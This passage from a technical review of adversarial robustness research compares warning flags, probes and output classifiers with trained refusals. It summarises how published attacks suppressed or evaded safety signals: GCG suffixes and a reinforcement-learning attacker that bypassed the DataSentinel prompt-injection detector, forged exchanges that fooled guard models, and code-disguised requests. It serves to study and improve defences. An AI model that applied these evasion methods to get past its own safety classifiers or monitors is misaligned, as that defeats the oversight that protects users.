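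Their attack has no target reply. It learns a set of directions, each of which the program can add to the model's activations at an early layer. For every direction, the program measures the average change this causes at a deeper layer over a batch of harmful requests. The changes c₁ to c_K form the columns of a matrix C, and the attack makes the nuclear norm of that matrix, the sum of its singular values, as large as possible:

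$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K} \; \|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(C), \qquad C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$$

The norm is larger when the directions have large effects that differ from each other. If two directions each cause a change of length 1, the norm is 1.41 when the changes are identical and 2 when they are at right angles. Because each column is an average over many requests, a direction also has to change the model in a similar way across requests. The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all the directions while keeping its answers to harmless ones the same.

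Chen and colleagues tested three models with seven attacks. The next table gives the average score for three of these attacks on StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, where higher means more harmful. CodeChameleon disguises a request as a programming task, and the multilingual attack translates it. The last column is the percentage of harmless but borderline requests that the model refused. "Targeted" is the latent adversarial training that Sheshadri and colleagues developed.

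| Model and training | TAP | Multilingual | CodeChameleon | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAT | 12.7 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, target-free | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 21.2 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, targeted | 7.8 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
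| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 7.7 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, target-free | 6.3 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 65.5 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B, targeted | 19.3 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B, DAT | 14.1 | 9.9 | 21.4 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7B, target-free | 11.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

The older methods carried over fairly well to new languages, cutting the multilingual score by more than half on every model. They hardly helped against CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code. Target-free training lowered the CodeChameleon score by roughly two thirds, and Chen and colleagues found that some of the directions it learned had made the model answer in code without being asked to. Target-free training had a smaller advantage over the older methods against TAP, which rewrites requests in ordinary language.

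Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation on Qwen to test whether the variety or the number of directions was responsible. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both worked better than training on a single targeted direction. They conclude that variety was responsible. Training on 64 *similar* directions would have tested this more directly, because going from one direction to 64 increased both the number and the variety.

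A flag token could also miss harmful content in forms it wasn't trained on. The red flag's harmful training answers came from a model with its refusal direction removed, so most of them are probably plain compliance. The flag carried over to Japanese, but a developer who wants it to work on harmful content written as code or as a story should probably include such answers in the training data, whatever attack the inner step uses.

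### A detector trained against attacks on its own signal

DataSentinel is one of the few safety signals that developers trained against suppression and other teams then attacked. It looks for prompt injection in text that an application, such as an email assistant, reads from outside sources.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) screens the text with a second model, the detector. The detector is told to repeat a secret key, a random string of seven characters, and to ignore the text that follows. The system flags the text if the key is missing from the detector's output, because the detector has then probably followed an instruction hidden in the text. The missing key is the safety signal, and an attacker suppresses it by getting the detector to repeat the key anyway.

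An ordinary model ignores some injected instructions and repeats the key anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the detector to be easier to distract, and used a min-max game to do so. The inner step looks for a contaminated text x that minimises

$$-\log p_g(k \mid d, x) \;-\; \alpha \log p_f(y \mid s, x)$$

The first term makes the detector g likely to output the key k after the detection instruction d. The second makes the application's model f likely to give the attacker's chosen output y after the application's own instruction s. This is the joint objective from flag training in another form. The outer step then updates the detector to minimise

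$$\log p_g(k \mid d, x^*) \;-\; \beta \log p_g(k \mid d, x_{\text{clean}})$$

so that it loses the key on attacked text and keeps it on clean text.

To save time, the team optimised only one short string in the inner step and inserted it into every training example. Each of the three rounds consisted of ten GCG steps followed by 500 updates to the detector. The procedure took about three hours on one GPU and cost $0.90 by the team's calculation.

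In the original tests, DataSentinel almost never flagged clean text and missed at most 7% of the attacks of each of nine existing kinds. This robustness carried over to new topics, since all the training texts were news items with a request for a summary, while the tests used seven tasks, including spam detection and grammar correction.

The team also ran adaptive attacks that targeted the signal. In the strongest, the attacker knew everything about both models but not the key, and optimised the entire contaminated text for 50 GCG steps. The goal was to make the application classify the sentiment of a text instead of doing its real task. Averaged over the six other tasks, DataSentinel missed 2% of these attacks. The same scheme with an ordinary model as the detector missed 33%, and a detector fine-tuned without the inner attack missed 28%. This comparison, of a kind missing from STShield's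 ablation, suggests that training on signal-suppressing attacks was responsible for most of the improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the version without the inner attack also used different training examples and twice as many updates.

DataSentinel missed 87% of the attacks when the attacker's task and the application's real task were both sentiment classification. Liu and colleagues explain that the attacker then needs only altered data that leads to the wrong answer, so there is no injected instruction to distract the detector.

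### What outside attackers found

Other teams bypassed DataSentinel within six months of its publication. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) reduced the detection rate of this type of detector to as low as 1.5%, with the injected task succeeding up to 88% of the time. They needed neither the weights nor any optimisation. They blame the detector's design, because training a detector to follow injected instructions also makes it easier for an attacker to control.

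*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported attacks on 12 defences, most of which had claimed near-zero attack success rates. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For DataSentinel, the attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It got past the detector in every case tested, and the application then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attacker's task was different from the application's own (the two were spam detection and sentiment classification), so the exception that Liu and colleagues had found does not explain the failure.

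*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) evaded DataSentinel with a 20-token suffix generated by GCG, the same search algorithm DataSentinel had used in its training.

Detectors without this kind of training did no better. When Nasr and colleagues let the attacker see a detector's confidence score, the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against three commonly used detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that Attention Tracker, which had done well on existing attacks, was much less effective against attacks optimised to evade it.

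Nasr and colleagues think that training on a fixed collection of attacks gives little protection. Meta SecAlign's attack success rate, for example, was reported as 2% but rose to 96% under their attack. They think that only training that optimises new attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack in the loop. DataSentinel did optimise its attacks this way, but its loop contained only one short string and 30 search steps in total, so an attacker that could write whole sentences had far more options.

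This case is limited evidence about flag tokens, because DataSentinel judges an input by whether it distracts a model, whereas a flag responds to harmful text that the model has already begun to write. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave their attackers large budgets, so their results don't show how much effort an attack required. The case gives more reason to doubt developers' tests of their own signals, since an adaptive test of 50 steps had produced an estimated miss rate of about 2%, which was far too low.

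### Training attacks, test attacks and results

The next table compares these results with two from earlier sections. "No signal" means the defence trains refusals, so the test had nothing to suppress.

| Defence | Training attack | Test attack | What changed | Signal targeted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, five models | GCG, 20-token suffix | GCG, up to 120 tokens | Larger budget | No signal | Success at least 30% lower |
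| CAT, six models | Embeddings | Six text attacks | Embeddings to tokens, algorithm | No signal | Success lower in 35 of 36 cases |
| CAT, Llama 3 8B | Embeddings | Inpainting | Embeddings to tokens, algorithm | No signal | 88% success |
| DAT, Llama 3 8B | Embeddings of generated prompts | Inpainting | New requests | No signal | 32% success |
| Target-free, Qwen2.5-7B | Activations | Translated requests | Language | No signal | Harm score 15.8 → 3.7 |
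| Target-free, Qwen2.5-7B | Activations | CodeChameleon | Algorithm | No signal | Harm score 23.3 → 6.3 |
| STShield, Llama 2 7B | Embeddings, aimed at the verdict | AmpleGCG | Embeddings to tokens, algorithm | No | 100% → 12% without a refusal phrase |
| OAT probe, Llama 3 8B | Embeddings, 32 rounds | Embeddings, 16,384 steps | Larger budget | Yes | Probe caught 0% |
| DataSentinel, developers' test | GCG on one short string | GCG on the whole text, 50 steps | Larger budget, adaptive | Yes | 2% missed, or 87% if the tasks matched |
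| DataSentinel, July 2025 | GCG on one short string | Hand-designed attack | Algorithm, adaptive | Yes | As few as 1.5% detected |
| DataSentinel, October 2025 | GCG on one short string | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Algorithm, adaptive | Yes | Bypassed in every case |

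## Is a warning signal easier to defend than the answer itself?

The attacks on OAT's probes and on DataSentinel show that a signal can fail even after developers train it against suppression. Refusals also fail under attack, so a developer choosing between the two needs to know which one adversarial training protects better. None of the experiments on flags, verdicts and probes compared a signal with a refusal after training both against equally strong attacks. The case for either side therefore rests largely on argument, older work with image classifiers, and work on classifiers that filter text.

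### Why a signal might be easier to defend

A flag-trained model only has to make one yes-or-no decision, whereas a refusal-trained model has to write a different reply to every attacked request. The flag-trained model also gets many chances to catch an attack, because the provider blocks the reply if the flag crosses the threshold at any position. If an attack had a 90% chance of keeping the flag below the threshold at each position, and the positions were independent, its chance of doing so at all of 50 positions would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

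The signal can also detect the harmful content in the reply. An attacker can disguise a request as a story, a program or a string of odd tokens, but the reply still has to contain usable instructions. The main exception is a reply that is also disguised, such as one written in a cipher that the attacker decodes afterwards.

### Why it might not be

The attacked request stays in the model's context at every position of the reply, so one perturbation can make the model comply and also lower the flag's probability throughout. In that case, the flag's 50 chances to appear are far from independent. If the flag always appeared at either all 50 positions or none, the attack would succeed 90% of the time instead of 0.5%.

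With a single decision, the attacker also has only one number to lower, and many small changes can add up to a large effect on it. Suppose the flag's score is a weighted sum of 4,000 numbers, with weights of average size 0.05. Moving each number by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 4,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 4, which is enough to lower a probability from 0.5 to 0.018.

### What a separate output classifier changes

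If a separate classifier reads only the model's reply, perturbing the request can lower the classifier's score only by changing that reply. The attacker therefore has to find a request that makes the model write something useful to the attacker that the classifier still scores as harmless.

Attacking the classifier is harder, but text in the reply can still mislead it, as the forged exchanges in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* do. Special tokens marking the boundaries of the text to be judged did not help by themselves because, without training, the guard ignored them. With the markers, it judged 76.8% of attacks with new forgeries to be safe, compared with 75.0% without them. Two defences that needed no training stopped every attack of the kinds used to train the guard, but let through about 23% of attacks of other kinds.

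A classifier that sees only the reply also lacks context. "Yes, about 40 grams" could be part of a recipe or of something dangerous. The developer can show the classifier the request as well, but this exposes it to the attacker's text. The attacker then needs text that works on both the classifier and the model that answers, which is harder to find than text that works on one model, though jailbreaks sometimes transfer between models.

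Anthropic's earlier system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for the input and the output. The team tried two ways for each classifier to give its verdict, either as an ordinary token or as a score from a small added output layer. The token worked better for both classifiers, possibly because it draws on the model's existing knowledge of language. The team still chose the added layer for the output classifier because it simplified checking a reply as it streams to the user.

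A provider with a flag-trained model could get part of the same protection without a second model. It could run the same model again on the reply, with a neutral request in place of the attacked one, and read the flag from that pass. This takes extra computation and loses the context of the original request, but the perturbation could then affect the flag only through the words of the reply.

### Detectors for altered images

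Researchers working on image classifiers faced a similar choice some years earlier. Training a network to label altered images correctly was difficult, so several teams tried to detect the alterations instead.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to the inner layers of a frozen image classifier, much as a developer attaches a probe to a language model. The classifier sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. For every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, the detector was right more than 80% of the time about whether an image had been altered (guessing would give 50%). None of those attacks was designed to evade the detector.

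The team then built one that did. Each step moves the image x in a direction that raises both the classifier's loss on the true category and the detector's loss on the label "altered":

$$x_{n+1} = \text{Clip}\Big\{x_n + \alpha\big[(1-\lambda)\,\text{sgn}(\nabla J_{\text{class}}) + \lambda\,\text{sgn}(\nabla J_{\text{det}})\big]\Big\}$$

The signal-suppressing attack takes the sign of each gradient before combining them, so a gradient that has become small counts as much as a large one. λ is the weight on suppression, and clipping keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. With λ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than guessing, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%.

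To harden the detector, Metzen and colleagues generated new attacks for every batch and drew λ at random between 0 and 1 for each. The hardened detector was right more than 70% of the time whatever λ the attacker used. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the inputs that fool both networks are a small subset of those that fool the classifier, and that training the detector either shrinks this subset or makes it harder for a gradient search to find. Developers now apply the same method to flags and probes. This early success was modest, because a detector that is right 70% of the time on an even mix of altered and unaltered images could be raising false alarms on 30% of the unaltered ones.

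A few months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past ten detectors from seven papers. For each one, they wrote a loss function for fooling the classifier and evading the detector at the same time. The next table shows how much they had to change an image on average, measured as the overall (Euclidean) distance from the original. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

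| Detector | Images | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output category for altered images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Randomised network, checked for agreement | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Comparison with typical inner activations | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

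The extra output category is most similar to a flag token, since both add an output to an existing network. It increased the size of the change an attack needed by only about 10%, and the attack succeeded every time. But its developers had trained it once on a fixed set of altered images, not on attacks that tried to suppress it. Carlini and Wagner also appear to have tested the version of Metzen and colleagues' detector that learned from fixed attacks, because they trained it the same way as the separate detector network. Their result therefore doesn't show that the hardened version fails.

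The choice of loss had a large effect on these tests. The first joint attack on the randomised network failed because the combined score gave the search no useful gradient, and the detector caught 60% of the altered images. After Carlini and Wagner rewrote the loss, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A developer who stopped at the first attack would have concluded that the detector worked fairly well.

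### Rejecting inputs the classifier is unsure about

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, used the classifier's own confidence as the signal. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give an altered image its correct label with high confidence. Their method teaches it to become less sure as the alteration δ grows. For K categories, the training target is

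$$\tilde{y} = a\,y + (1-a)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad a = \Big(1 - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\epsilon}\Big)^{10}$$

where y puts all the probability on the correct category and 1/K spreads it evenly. At half the maximum alteration, a is already about 0.001, so the target is close to "no idea". The system then rejects anything below a confidence threshold, which the team set so that it rejected at most 1% of the unaltered images that the network classified correctly.

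During training, the inner step searched for changes that made the network confident in a wrong category, because only those would pass the threshold. It could change each pixel slightly. The test also used attacks that changed each pixel by twice as much, were limited only in the overall change, or changed just a few pixels. The figures are error rates in percent on the inputs the system accepted, under the worst attack the team found for each image. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

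| Images and training | Attack used in training | Twice as large | Overall change limited | Few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary adversarial training | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 73.6 |
| SVHN, confidence-calibrated | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 23.0 |

Networks given ordinary adversarial training could also reject inputs, so the difference comes from the training target. Training for low confidence on attacked images made robustness carry over much better to new kinds of attack, although on CIFAR-10 neither method withstood larger alterations. Stutz and colleagues explain that a network can sensibly extend low confidence, but not a confident label, to images far from any it has seen.

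The tests also show that a developer can easily underestimate the error rate by running too few attacks. On SVHN, the best single attack on the new method produced an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image over 84 attack runs raised it to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the two rates were closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%.

### A theorem linking detection and classification

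*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved a limit on how much easier detection can be than classification. The theorem applies to a detector that either labels or rejects each input. The detector is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for each altered version within distance ε, either labels it correctly or rejects it. β is the share of inputs on which the detector is not robust.

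The theorem states that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier, with no option to reject, that labels every altered version within distance ε/2 correctly for all but a share β of inputs. The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for an input x′ within distance ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and use the label of x′. If there is none, guess.

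To see why this works, take an x on which the detector is robust and an altered version x̂ within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct by definition. If it rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 and the detector accepts x. Whatever x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

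So x′ is within ε of x, and since the detector accepts x′, its label for x′ must be correct. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in the second step is far too slow for a real network, so the theorem doesn't give developers a practical classifier. Tramèr used it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector's reported results implied 75% accuracy under attacks of size 2.9, which would mean a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45 was possible. The best classifier known at the time reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, and other researchers had already broken many of those detectors. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 gives a slow but robust detector at ε.

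### Detecting harm is not detecting a perturbation

The image detectors looked for alterations to a picture, which an attacker could make almost invisible. A flag is meant to mark harmful replies, and an attacker can't shrink the harm in the same way because the harmful answer is the goal. The failures that Carlini and Wagner found are therefore weak evidence that flags must fail. Their method still applies to flags, as does the warning that training on fixed attacks gives little protection against an attack on the detector itself.

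The result from Stutz and colleagues is less relevant to the choice between flags and refusals. Rejection transferred well because it is the same response whatever the image, while the correct label varies. Refusals are already much the same for every harmful request, so a flag has no similar advantage over them. Language models also receive many harmless inputs that look strange, such as code, mixed languages or text with typos, so a provider can't reject everything unfamiliar.

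With a small change, Tramèr's argument also works for flags. Suppose a flag goes off on every altered version of a harmful input within distance ε and stays silent on unaltered harmless inputs. A classifier can then label an input harmless if the flag stays silent on at least one input within ε/2 of it, and harmful otherwise. By the same triangle inequality, this classifier is right about both harmful and harmless inputs after any alteration of up to ε/2. Tolerating false alarms on altered harmless inputs therefore at most doubles the distance at which the developer can hope for robustness. The argument requires a true measure of distance, which exists for embedding attacks but not in any obvious form for a request rewritten as a story.

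However, the limit only matters if the attacker can change the evidence the flag relies on. In a jailbreak, the attacker changes the request, and the reply is still harmful. If the flag depended only on the reply, no change to the request, however large, would affect it as long as the model wrote the same reply. A model that has to refuse at its first token must decide from the altered request alone. This is the best theoretical reason to expect a signal to be easier to defend than a refusal.

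A warning flag is easier to defend than the answer only as far as the model has learned to judge the reply, which training doesn't guarantee. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained the flag from the first token of the reply, the model relied heavily on the request. A developer can test for this by keeping a reply produced under attack fixed, replacing the request with a neutral one, and measuring how much the flag's probability rises. A large rise would mean that the attack had suppressed the flag through the request.

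### Human attackers and an injury classifier

A classifier can miss harm that is plain in the text. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to filter a story generator's output. Given three sentences of a story and a generated next sentence, it had to decide whether the new sentence introduced an injury. They trained it on passages that contractors wrote to contain an injury but receive a low score, and on GPT-3's paraphrases of these passages. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements.

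The team measured robustness by how long a contractor needed to find one successful attack:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Doubling an attacker's time is a real but small gain. The training made no measurable difference on ordinary text, where every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. Attacks on the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that the training left old weaknesses in place instead of creating new ones.

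The classifier missed so few injuries on ordinary text because its threshold was only about 0.2%. At that threshold it also rejected around a quarter of harmless passages, but readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones because the generator could try another sentence. A chat provider that blocks flagged replies outright could not accept that many false alarms, but one that replaces them with newly generated replies might be able to use a lower threshold than usual.

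Daniel Ziegler (dmz, 2022) was later more critical in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. A colleague had needed about 40 minutes with the tool to write a sentence that described a violent death outright and still scored 0.10%, below the threshold. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' passages, a kind of shortcut that a flag can also learn from perturbed embeddings. The contractors had mostly submitted borderline injuries because the team had asked for the lowest possible score. Ziegler recommended rewarding them for the most blatant failures and retraining much more often, so that they couldn't keep repeating a tactic that worked.

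This is a harder test than a flag would normally face. The contractors could write the harmful sentence themselves, whereas a jailbreak has to get the model to write it. The classifier was also small (304 million parameters) and sometimes failed because of poor reading comprehension.

### Classifiers that keep training on new attacks

More recent projects retrain a classifier as new attacks appear. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that existing guards such as Llama Guard stopped as few as 12% of attacks when the type of jailbreak was missing from their training data. Its own guard detects prompts that look unlike its training data and then learns from them. It detected 96% of new jailbreaks this way, and it stopped every attack of a new type after a median of two updates, half as many as Llama Guard needed with the same procedure. This shortens how long a new jailbreak works, but the first attempts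 may still get through. The test used ten known jailbreak methods, and none of the ones the paper names adapts to the guard.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, put an adaptive attacker into the training loop. The attacker keeps a pool of strategies for disguising requests. It adds new ones from public sources, combines and mutates old ones, and learns from failures which strategy to try next. For each training prompt x, it makes a limited number of attempts to find a disguised version x̃ that the guard G misjudges, and the guard then trains on both:

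$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(G(\tilde{x}),\, y\big) + \text{CE}\big(G(x),\, y\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, and y is the correct label, harmful or harmless. The attacker also disguises harmless prompts and looks for those that cause false alarms. This is the same precaution as perturbing harmless requests in flag training.

The finished guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine benchmarks and let through nearly all the prompts on six benchmarks of harmless prompts. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how well the guard would resist an attacker who keeps searching after training stops. The attacker used to train the guard succeeded more than 92% of the time against models from two earlier projects, which had trained the chat model itself in a similar loop. This doesn't show that guards are easier to harden than chat models, because those models had trained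 against different attackers. The guard also reads only the prompt, so its results can't show how much a classifier gains from seeing the harmful answer.
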